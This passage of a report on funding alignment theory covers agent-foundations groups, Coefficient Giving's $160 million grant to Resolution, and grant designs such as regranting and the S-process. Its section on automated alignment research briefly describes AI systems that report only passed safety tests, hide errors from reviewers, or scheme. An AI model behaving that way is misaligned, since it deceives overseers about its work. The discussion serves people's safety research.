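|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | 2023 | At least $4.4m | Core team of four in 2023 | Merging into Resolution, June 2026 |
| Simplex | 2024 | $74,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus undisclosed sums | Two founders in 2024 | Astera grantee, August 2025 |
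| LawZero | 2025 | Over $35m, and up to C$300m promised | 15 at launch | Expanding to Berlin |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | $55,000 | Leake and several others planned | Unclear |
| CORAL | Unclear | About $400,000 spent in one year | Two | Seeking researchers and money |
| Dovetail | 2024 | Undisclosed grants from ARIA and the Long-Term Future Fund | Two leaders, four to six others planned | Recruiting, April 2026 |

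These histories suggest that donors paid for theory they could see tested on neural networks and left agent foundations to small private funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round comes closest to a fair comparison, because the applicants went through the same process. All of Timaeus's $343,000 came from the Main Track, a panel of six. That panel recommended nothing for Eisenstat or MIRI, whose combined $157,000 came from a separate panel of three. MIRI is a weak example because it was leaving research by then, but Eisenstat's case fits the pattern.

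The fund's panels change, however, and in 2025 the Main Track panel included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That year the fund gave $79,000 to the Agent Foundations Field Network. Because so few people make the decisions, one or two appointments could affect funding for theory more than any general view of theory does.

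ARIA supported both CORAL and Dovetail with public money, while small private funds backed Timaeus before any larger funder did. Agent foundations research lacked a funder ready to increase support from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. Open Philanthropy did this for Timaeus in the same year that it told agent foundations applicants to expect a high bar.

Experiments on neural networks were not always necessary for funding, nor were they enough by themselves. Simplex had striking results in 2024 but still couldn't raise enough from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the salaries it wanted. LawZero had $30 million before it had a working Scientist AI, and Coefficient Giving backed Jacob Tsimerman's institute while he was still setting it up. For the largest sums, a founder's reputation seems to have counted at least as much as the type of research. LawZero's founder, Yoshua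 Bengio, has a Turing Award, and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal.

Some of the gap also reflects what the work costs. LawZero's first budget was about $1.3 million per employee per year, while CORAL spent about $200,000 per researcher. That did not leave CORAL's researchers badly underfunded, but CORAL had difficulty adding people, only partly because of money. The first item on Kosoy's list of ways the hire could fail was not finding anyone suitable. Altair had turned away some applicants because they were too advanced for him to help. Timaeus was short of senior researchers too, but a newcomer who can run experiments on small networks can be useful while still learning the theory.

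The agent foundations groups now have fewer places to apply for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave money to Leake, Kosoy and Altair, is closing. ARIA's grant to Kosoy has ended, and the programme that funded Dovetail has shifted its focus to cybersecurity.

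## Why did Coefficient Giving put $160 million into Resolution?

Resolution is a non-profit that researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus launched in June 2026. They want to pursue several kinds of alignment theory in one organisation and have AI systems do much of the work. In July, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, the foundation's largest technical AI safety grant at the time. AI's progress in mathematics since June has strengthened the case for the plan, but it is much less clear that AI can decide which theorems would make a superintelligence safe.

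### Two teams become one

Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, was AISI's chief scientist and now holds that post at Resolution. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory and became head of research at Timaeus. Resolution named five more founders in its launch post: Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Other researchers from both groups also joined. The main office is in Berkeley, with some staff in London and Melbourne, and the founders hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028.

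The organisation was called Sequent for its first two weeks, until the founders discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification start-up under the same name a month earlier. Irving gives two meanings for the new name. In logic, resolution is a basic method of generating proofs. In geometry, resolving a singularity means redescribing a shape with sharp points or crossings so that it becomes smooth and easier to analyse. Singular learning theory relies on this technique.

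AISI lost some of the people who had run the Alignment Project, which may help explain why it dropped its plan for a second round in 2026. University theorists had lost a fund that was open to anyone, while a large new employer was hiring.

### A grant agreed in six weeks

The grant gives Resolution a base of $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution says the money will pay for AI models to reason about theory and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. Salaries will be well above those at universities and other non-profits, but staff won't get the shares that AI companies offer.

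Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Since Resolution announced the money in the week of 10 July, the talks must have started by about the end of May, before the public launch. The Alignment Project took about five months after its application deadline to award grants of no more than £1 million each. Coefficient Giving's base grant alone would pay for roughly 180 projects at the Alignment Project's average grant size.

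Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals offers a clue to why it funded Resolution. The call suggested that AI assistants might do much of the basic research, and Resolution is a large bet on that idea. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", but that doesn't explain why the foundation made it.

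The foundation had also said that the field was short of money and people rather than research paradigms. Resolution plans to spend part of its money on computing, so it needs fewer people for each result. Coefficient Giving also knew the founders through Timaeus, which it had funded since 2025. Two months after the grant, it launched Project Tailwind and asked founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Resolution's founders describe large-scale alignment theory in similar terms.

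### The founders' case

AI companies mostly study alignment in situations they control, such as training and tests. A superintelligent AI would also act in situations the companies don't control, such as projects that run for months in the real world. Resolution's founders call the companies' methods reactive. The methods work on problems researchers have noticed, but nobody can say in advance when they will stop working. The founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, which they think could happen within a few years. They accept that they can't fully prove safety and expect to settle for much less.

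They don't know of any single approach that is likely to succeed, so they plan to try several. If five approaches each had a 15% chance, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%.

Partial successes might also combine, with a result from one area filling a gap in another.

The founders rely on AI because this work would take too long at the usual pace of mathematics. In June they pointed to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025, and to AI's recent refutation of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous guess about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. They also think theory is a good subject to automate. AI agents can produce far more experiments than anyone can read, and many will falsely suggest progress. A proof, or even a good sketch of one, can show which directions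 are worth following.

Finally, the founders argue for a large organisation. Companies may keep their most capable models private for long periods and share them only with outsiders who can protect them from theft. Good security is expensive, and one large organisation can spread the cost over all its projects. The founders also want researchers to exchange ideas more often, since groups that compare notes every six months would do so only six times in three years.

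The security argument is the better of the two. Researchers can exchange ideas through visits, joint projects and conferences without merging, but a two-person group like CORAL has no easy way to satisfy an AI company's security team.

### What is an asymptotic guarantee?

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level as some quantity grows, usually training time or the amount of data.

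For a simple example, imagine an AI that must choose between two ways of running a chemical plant, one of which fails 10 percentage points more often than the other. It tries each of them *n* times in a simulator and keeps the one that failed less. A standard result in probability limits the chance that it keeps the worse one to

e^(−nΔ²),

where Δ is the difference in failure rates, here 0.1. With 100 trials of each, the limit is 37%, which isn't much comfort. With 1,000 trials it is about 0.005%.

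This works because there are only two options and the AI tries both of them many times, assuming the simulator resembles the plant. Theorists have proved comparable results for some reinforcement-learning algorithms, but not for neural networks or any other kind of learner that could plausibly become a superintelligence. Training can't try every setting of a billion parameters, so it follows one path through the possible settings, which may end at a poor solution. The finished network will also receive inputs unlike any in its training.

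Resolution therefore aims to prove guarantees that start from an assumption about training, for instance that two AI debaters reach an equilibrium, rather than a guarantee for neural networks. Experimenters would then try to make real training match the assumption as closely as possible. The founders admit that the assumptions may never strictly hold.

How much it matters if training narrowly misses the equilibrium depends on the theorem. Resolution will need theorems under which a small miss can raise the chance of unsafe behaviour only slightly, because if the smallest deviation can ruin the result, getting close is worth nothing. It will also need to know how much training is enough, since a guarantee is useless if it takes effect only after an impractical amount of computing.

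### Five areas and a handful of directors

Resolution listed five areas that interest it, most of which other groups had already started:

| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate, related ways of supervising stronger AI, and LawZero's Scientist AI |
| Learning theory | Singular learning theory, Simplex's computational mechanics and other theories of what networks learn |
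| Heuristic arguments | Mathematical explanations of what a model knows, and estimates of very rare failures |
| Game theory | Mechanism design, agent foundations, and games between programs that can read each other's code |
| Personas | The few underlying traits that may account for much of a model's behaviour |

The founders' main example of how these could help each other combines their own two teams' work, on singular learning theory and debate. Singular learning theory may show when in training a model is easiest to influence, but it can't show what the model should be like. Debate is meant to help people judge what good behaviour is, but using it to supervise a whole training run would be expensive. If learning theory showed that a model learns to flatter users during one short stretch of training, developers could concentrate their best supervision there.

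Learning theory could also show which equilibria training actually reaches, which matters because the proofs about debate hold only at equilibrium.

Resolution will start with only some of the five areas, depending on which research directors it can hire. Each director will report to Irving but have a lot of freedom over their team's research, culture and hiring. The founders chose this structure so that, as in a small group, a leader with strong opinions can pursue an unusual idea without much coordination. The structure will preserve variety only if Irving keeps funding ideas he doubts, which will be hard when computing is limited and everyone believes time is short.

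### How much of the theory can AI do?

The founders' bet on AI mathematics looks much safer now than it did in June. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the best AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, had solved dozens in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859.

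*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October were counterexamples. This is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would make it less useful to people who want to prove that something is safe.

These results were also cheap. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and got a result on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost $1,100 to $11,000, counting the failures. At that rate, $10 million would buy between 900 and 9,000 results, so Resolution would run out of well-posed questions long before it ran out of money.

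Alignment theory does have some well-posed questions. For example, AISI had asked mathematicians to settle whether finding a good estimator for prover-estimator debate always takes exponential time, and an AI might now do so in an afternoon.

### Choosing what to prove

Most of alignment theory is not yet in that form. Resolution's founders wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are clearly worse at it than the best human researchers.

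Honesty, for example, is hard to define. A theorist could call an AI honest if it almost never makes a false statement. An AI that ran ten safety tests, failed seven and reported only the three it passed would meet that definition. The theorist could instead require that talking to the AI make people's beliefs more accurate overall, but that would allow the AI to tell a serious lie as long as it corrected several smaller mistakes. If an AI correctly proved that a training method achieves either kind of honesty, a proof checker would accept the proof, yet the trained model could still deceive people.

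*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in November, raises a related objection. It argues that conceptual research, which includes deciding what to measure and what to aim for, is harder to automate than experiments because nothing reliably signals progress. Resolution's founders argue the reverse, that an AI has more ways to check its work when doing theory than when trying to raise a test score. Both are right about different parts of the job. Once someone has stated a theorem, a proof checker is an excellent way to test a proof of it, but it can't show whether the theorem was worth stating.

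Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason to spend charitable money on the harder part, automating conceptual work. AI companies will automate experiments anyway, because the same abilities speed up their ordinary research. Conceptual work is less likely to be automated without a deliberate effort, though he warns that automating it could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

### The founders' own warning

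A month before the launch, Irving, Pfau and others published the most detailed case against relying on automated alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that this plan could end in disaster even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage the work.

They call a research task crisp if experts agree on what counts as success, as with proving a stated theorem, and fuzzy if experts may not agree. Judging how much a laboratory result reveals about a future superintelligence is a fuzzy task, and people are often bad at it. An AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. Some will be mistakes no person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tests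 a model for hidden aims and puts the name of the test in a file the model can read.

Combining the results is also a problem. If ten independent papers each doubled the odds that a new model is safe rather than scheming, they would reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%. Treating the papers as independent would then understate the probability of scheming by a factor of about 50, even if every paper was carefully done.

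In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an error this way if the first clear sign of it is a dangerous AI already in use.

Experimental evidence so far fits this picture. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares automated researchers with 28 experienced safety researchers on ten known failures. Public benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten, and the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, according to the paper.

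To guard against errors in automated research, Resolution plans to check theory and experiment against each other, have models from different companies review each other's work, and let people with good judgement choose the direction. These checks should catch many errors, but they may not catch a bad definition if the proofs and the experiments both use it. The founders say they are not confident automation will work in time. The plan is also somewhat circular, because Resolution hopes to use automated research to develop better scalable oversight, which is one of the things that would make automated research trustworthy.

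Others doubt that any organisation of this kind can succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Irving at Iliad's conference in August. According to gustaf's (2026) record in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving strongly disagreed. Resolution would have some value even if Yudkowsky is right, because it also plans to look for proof that alignment is hard and publicise what it finds.

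### More variety or less?

Resolution adds a lot of theoretical research to a field that had little. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff, including engineers and support staff, while the 2025 headcount found 12 people in total working in agent foundations and at the Alignment Research Center. Its founders believe that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that anyone who joined a company to do something different would be drawn into urgent work on current models.

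Theorists can also work at RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a new non-profit founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields. Its founders want to turn the vague idea of AI safety into exact definitions and build systems that provably meet them, as cryptographers did for secrecy. They also plan to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine safe parts into a larger system.

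But the grant also concentrates control over several approaches. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, Irving oversees all the directors, and Timaeus has given up its independence. The approaches also share some assumptions, most importantly that AI will soon be able to do much of the research. Suppose the five approaches in the earlier example, each with a 15% chance of success, all depend on successful automation. If automation has a 50% chance of succeeding, and each approach has a 30% chance if it does, each approach still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 56% to 42%. The founders reply that working together lets a team that hits an obstacle warn the others. That is true, but a warning doesn't help if the obstacle stops every team.

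Agent foundations could gain less than its place on the list suggests, because the founders hope to apply deep ideas from long-term agendas like it to existing language models. That might make some of those ideas useful, but it is also the same drift towards language models that PIBBSS noticed among its fellows.

Small groups may lose researchers to Resolution, and a group of two or three theorists might not survive the loss of one. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they will be competing with everybody else for them. Resolution can pay more than most non-profits, and it has a financial reason to recruit quickly because part of the $52 million depends on hiring success.

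Resolution's independence from AI companies is one of its clearest strengths, but it is limited because Resolution needs access to the companies' best models, and a company could withdraw that access from a loud critic. The money it hopes to raise next would also come largely from AI. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this makes independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on how highly investors value those companies.

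Resolution will do the least for beginners, because it doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, even as Iliad hopes to train hundreds of them a year. The founders see this as a real drawback, because new ideas often come from young researchers, and they have asked for suggestions on how the field could create posts similar to postdoctoral jobs. Resolution could fund some of these posts itself, since its base grant includes what it describes only as a small budget for regranting to researchers elsewhere. A budget of $5 million, for example, would support 25 theorists for a year at CORAL's rate of about $200,000 each.

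## Which grant designs make speculative theory fundable?

In speculative theory, researchers try to define or prove something before anyone knows whether it is possible or useful. Ordinary grant panels tend to reject such work because few people can judge it, early results are rare, and panels usually average their members' scores. Alignment funders have tried several alternatives, from 300-word applications to giving researchers money to grant to others. The designs that best suit speculative theory let one well-informed person approve a grant, although nobody has tested them against ordinary review on alignment proposals.

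### Why panels turn theory down

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10:

| Proposal | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A new theory of agents | 10, 9, 3, 3, 3 | 5.6 |
| A new benchmark | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 |

A funder that ranks proposals by their average score will choose the benchmark, while one that lets a single reviewer champion a proposal, whatever the others think, could choose the theory. Which rule is better depends on why the reviewers disagree. Averaging discards the panel's best information if the two reviewers who favour the theory know the subject and have seen something the others missed, but it usefully protects against favouritism if they are friends of the applicant.

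These cases are hard to tell apart in alignment theory. So few people work on agent foundations that almost anyone qualified to review a proposal will know the applicant or compete for the same money. An experimenter can show a pilot result, but after three months a theorist may have only a definition and a list of ideas that didn't work. If a theorem is about systems that don't exist yet, reviewers may wait many years to learn whether they judged it correctly.

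### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy faced these problems in 2016, when it considered a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the main centre for agent foundations. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, four of which existed as papers. Two of the foundation's four technical advisers read each paper, as did outside reviewers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. For one paper, the foundation found only one outside reviewer with the right background. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

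The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared it to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation gave $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, partly because it doubted its own assessment. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI.

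MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, a stronger result about how to reason about unproved mathematics. No outside reviewer had assessed that result, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress. If that was true, the reviewers' low opinion was weak evidence about MIRI's progress.

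Open Philanthropy explains in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) that it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years largely because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The foundation now thought MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, so averaging their opinions would probably have left MIRI with a much smaller grant.

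The outside reviewers were too pessimistic about the mathematics, since the research they thought unlikely to be productive had already led to a stronger result. The advisers' doubts about its relevance have held up better. Logical induction has yet to help anyone align a real system, and MIRI gave up agent foundations in 2024. Funders might do well to have different people judge the mathematics and its relevance, because a mathematician who can tell whether a theorem is new and difficult may not know whether it would make AI safer.

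Few grants justify a review this thorough. If Dewey's time cost $100 an hour, his reading alone cost $10,000. That is 2% of a $500,000 grant, but it would be 20% of a $50,000 one.

### Evidence from other sciences

Most of the research on grant review comes from medicine. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 anonymised proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them out of 10. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored markedly lower. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own speciality, with the closest reviewers scoring about a point lower than the most distant.

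Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which makes their finding that evaluators give lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise convincing. This suggests that a fund could disadvantage agent foundations by sending those proposals to specialists and everything else to generalists. The evidence that evaluators also penalise novelty is weaker, because nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing it in other ways, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel projects are worse on average.

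Scientists seem to want more risk than funders take. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks proposals mainly by average score. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) gave successful biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented review scores and asked which they would fund. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance, a measure of how much the reviewers disagree. Those who worked closest to a project's subject had the strongest preference for projects whose reviewers disagreed.

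That preference would not be enough to get the theory proposal in the example funded. Its scores have a variance of about 10, which would add about one point and raise its score from 5.6 to 6.6, still below 7. A champion rule goes much further than these scientists wanted. Carson and colleagues measured only what scientists prefer, so their study doesn't show that proposals which divide reviewers produce better research.

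Another option is to fund people for longer. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes. HHMI funds researchers for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review, whereas NIH grants pay for defined projects over shorter periods. The HHMI researchers published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that were among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests they were taking more risks.

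HHMI picks its researchers for their promise, so this comparison depends on how well the study matched them with the prize winners. Nintil, a blog about science and progress, calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a scheme for a narrow elite would work as well for everyone else.

Some funders choose partly at random. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes the simplest partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, a survey of its applicants, only 25% thought the method inappropriate for these grants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports a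 wider range of applicants and winners after three years of a similar trial, but this doesn't show whether the lottery affected what the researchers discovered.

Austria has more evidence on the research itself. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives €50,000–175,000 for up to two years. A board screens anonymous proposals for risk and plausibility, a jury decides which are fundable, and a draw helps choose the winners. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis, which found that applicants' past citations mattered less than in the fund's ordinary grants, signs of novelty mattered more and the results varied more. The lottery may not explain all of these differences, because the programme also hides applicants' names and asks for risky ideas. A randomised trial could test the lottery's effect, but *Where next for partial randomisation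 of research funding* notes that some applicants might refuse to take part.

Only some of this applies to alignment theory. A lottery helps when reviewers can recognise sound proposals but can't rank them. In the example, the three reviewers who scored the theory 3 would probably have removed it before the draw. A lottery among the 101 teams on the Alignment Project's shortlist would have given each a 59% chance of funding, but it would not have helped an unusual idea that failed at the first stage.

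Hiding names would also do little, because readers in this field can often recognise an author from the terminology. Funding people for longer is more promising, but it requires evidence of past success. Scott Aaronson had a record in complexity theory before Open Philanthropy gave him a three-year grant, whereas someone who has worked only on agent foundations may have no results that outsiders know how to value. Some alignment researchers also expect very powerful AI to arrive before a five-year award would end.

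### Who decides, and when does the money arrive?

The table compares five designs that alignment funders have used or tried. ARIA's programme directors, who choose projects themselves, are another model.

| Design | Who decides | Main evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Foundation staff | 300 words, then a fuller plan | Decision in about two months |
| Alignment Project | A panel and selection board, from a shortlist | Up to 1,200 words, then a full proposal | Monthly payments after the work |
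| Regranting at Manifund | One expert with a budget | What the expert knows of the people and the idea | Sometimes within days |
| S-process | Several recommenders and the donors | Applications and the recommenders' own enquiries | Recommendations after two to five months or so |
| Prizes and retroactive funding | Judges or a later donor | Finished work | Payment after the result |

Short first applications save applicants a lot of time. Suppose a full proposal takes 40 hours to write and an expression of interest takes four. If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had written full proposals, they would have spent 32,000 hours. If everyone writes an expression of interest and only the 101 shortlisted teams write full proposals, the total is about 7,200 hours.

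Open Philanthropy aimed to respond to its 300-word applications within two weeks, and invited people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. For small grants, it expected to need only some further details and a short video call. This makes it easy for a mathematician to find out whether a funder is interested in an idea. But it is much harder to explain in 300 words why the field needs a new definition of agency than to propose a new test of a familiar problem. A residency that ends in a grant proposal, such as the one PIBBSS and Iliad designed, gives theorists more time to work out how to explain their ideas.

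UK AISI allowed applicants 500 words on the problem, 500 on the results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. It scheduled one week for reviewing the 800 applications, which totalled up to 960,000 words, so the reviewers can't have spent long on each idea.

### Five tests and a sponsor

To win an Alignment Project grant, an application had to pass all five of the fund's criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This is almost the opposite of a champion rule, because one serious weakness is enough for rejection. Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing all five is

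0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

A speculative theory might have a 95% chance on relevance, innovation and the quality of the team. But it might have only a 50% chance on feasibility, which requires a clear method and expected outcomes, and on actionability, which requires tangible results. Its chance of passing everything is

0.95³ × 0.5² ≈ 21%.

AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment and accepted research papers as deliverables, and at least five of the awards it publicised were for mainly theoretical work. A theorist with a specific conjecture can describe a method and say what an answer would look like. AISI's criteria are harder to meet for someone still looking for the right question, which may be one reason why none of those awards was clearly for agent foundations.

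AISI assigned experts, called research sponsors, to the shortlisted teams to help them improve their methods, scope and budgets. The same sponsors had reviewed the first applications, but AISI kept them off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias". This was sensible, since a sponsor might well favour a proposal they had helped to write, but it also excluded the person who had spent most time with the idea. AISI could keep some of the sponsors' knowledge by letting them give the panel a written opinion, labelled as coming from an advocate.

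As in its Challenge Fund, AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestones. A £450,000 grant over 18 months is £25,000 a month. If AISI took a month to approve each report, a team would need £50,000 of its own to cover the first two months. A university can do that more easily than a two-person theory group. AISI will consider one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

### Giving the money to a champion

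Some science funders give reviewers a "golden ticket" that lets them overrule the average score. CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes how reviewers for the Danish programme Villum Experiment work independently and can each back one application regardless of the other scores. The review form from Villum Fonden (2022), the foundation behind the programme, reserves this vote for a "truly extraordinary" application and requires a written comment. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel* warns that reviewers who wait until after a panel discussion to use their ticket may not dare to back a risky project that everyone else dislikes.

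In regranting, the person who champions a project also controls the money. Manifund gives experts budgets to grant at their own discretion, and 13 of these regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund (2026) proposed at least a similar programme for 2026 and hoped for $5 million, which would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with and 20 others $50,000 each. Manifund (2025) describes good regrants as "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to a project that the regrantor knows through their own contacts and that larger funders haven't yet found.

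A funder's personal knowledge of a researcher can make up for a lack of early results. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, notes that Evan Hubinger, one of the first four donors to Timaeus, had mentored its founder Jesse Hoogland and so knew more about him than a stranger could learn from an application. However, most public funders would treat a mentor's judgment of a former student as a conflict of interest, and regranting does not help an outsider whom no regrantor has met.

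Regranting doesn't particularly favour theory either. Of the six successes Manifund highlights in its 2026 appeal, only Timaeus is built on mathematical theory. The others include a newsletter about China and a set of questions that test AI systems for dangerous knowledge.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines several people's judgments in what it calls the S-process:

1. Organisations apply, and the fund appoints a panel of recommenders.
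2. Each recommender studies the applications and draws a curve for each one, showing how much good the first dollar would do, then the next, and so on.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. A computer program simulates each recommender spending part of the budget. It sends each dollar where that recommender thinks it would do most good, allowing for what the others have already given.
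5. The donors decide how much of the budget each recommender's judgment should control, look at the results and make the final decisions.

Suppose Ann and Ben each control $100,000. Ann values the first $60,000 for a theory group at 10 points per dollar, anything more at 2, and a benchmarking lab at 5. Ben values the theory group at 0 and the lab at 6. If the fund averaged their values, the theory group's first $60,000 would score 5 points per dollar and the lab would score 5.5, so the lab would get all $200,000. In the S-process, Ann gives $60,000 to the theory group and $40,000 to the lab, and Ben gives everything to the lab.

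This design only helps speculative theory if the panel includes someone willing to support it. Sam Eisenstat's agent foundations research, for example, received no money from the fund's main panel in 2024 and depended on a second panel.

The S-process can also be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce recommendations between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a new fund announced by Oliver Habryka in 2026, uses the S-process with quicker applications and reviews. It plans four rounds a year and set a deadline of 23 August for the first, with recommendations due two months later. A theorist whose salary is about to run out could plan around this schedule much more easily than an annual one.

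### Did the Timaeus grant grow 53-fold?

Manifund's strongest evidence for regranting is its first $143,000 for Timaeus. It asks what that money would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and its donors had been investors. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution, and compares this with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

(0.2 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 ≈ 53.

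At that rate, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire $5.2 million budget to date. Manifund assumes that each year's donations count as one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year.

But the calculation ignores dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first donors would have kept 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original stake. Their return would have been about 27-fold, turning the $143,000 into $3.9 million, which would not pay back the programme. It would do so only if Timaeus had sold less than about 12% a year.

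The 20% credit is also a guess. The original formula gives a 13-fold return with 5% credit and a 133-fold return with 50%, which is roughly Timaeus's share of the founding team.

The formula's largest problem is still that it measures value by the size of a later grant. A start-up's price partly reflects what investors expect it to earn, whereas Resolution's $160 million largely reflects what its plan costs. If Resolution could do the same research for $16 million, the early grant would appear a tenth as valuable.

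Timaeus might also have done nearly as well without Manifund. Richardson, who worked there, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. Hoogland says the grant let the team start months earlier, and thinks the public support helped persuade other funders. Months of extra research for $143,000 could still be excellent value, but that would not establish a 53-fold return.

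Manifund repeats the figure in its 2026 fundraising appeal, where it asks donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs, which would come to $250,000 if it reaches its $5 million target. It states its assumptions and acknowledges that it picked out its best grants, but one excellent grant is poor evidence of how often regrantors find promising theory early.

### Paying for results

A funder who can't predict which theories will succeed could wait and reward the ones that do. Impact markets extend this idea by letting investors pay for a project at the start in return for a share of any later reward. Manifund began as an attempt to build one. Its post *What happened to impact markets* reports that Manifund's small trials "didn't pan out" because the system was too complicated for the sums involved and few people had the skills of a good early investor.

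Prizes are a simpler design. In 2016, MIRI hoped to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety if it received enough money. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on how to make an AI report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Entrants could win without solving the whole problem, so the contest suited speculative work better than a single prize for a complete solution would have.

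Prizes pay theorists only after the work is done, so they suit professors with secure salaries much better than independent researchers. A prize also needs a question clear enough for judges to recognise an answer, and AI systems can now settle many such questions for a few thousand dollars each. Finding a good definition is harder than answering these questions, and the result is harder to judge, so a prize for definitions would again depend on qualified reviewers, who are in short supply.

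### When the answer is that an approach fails

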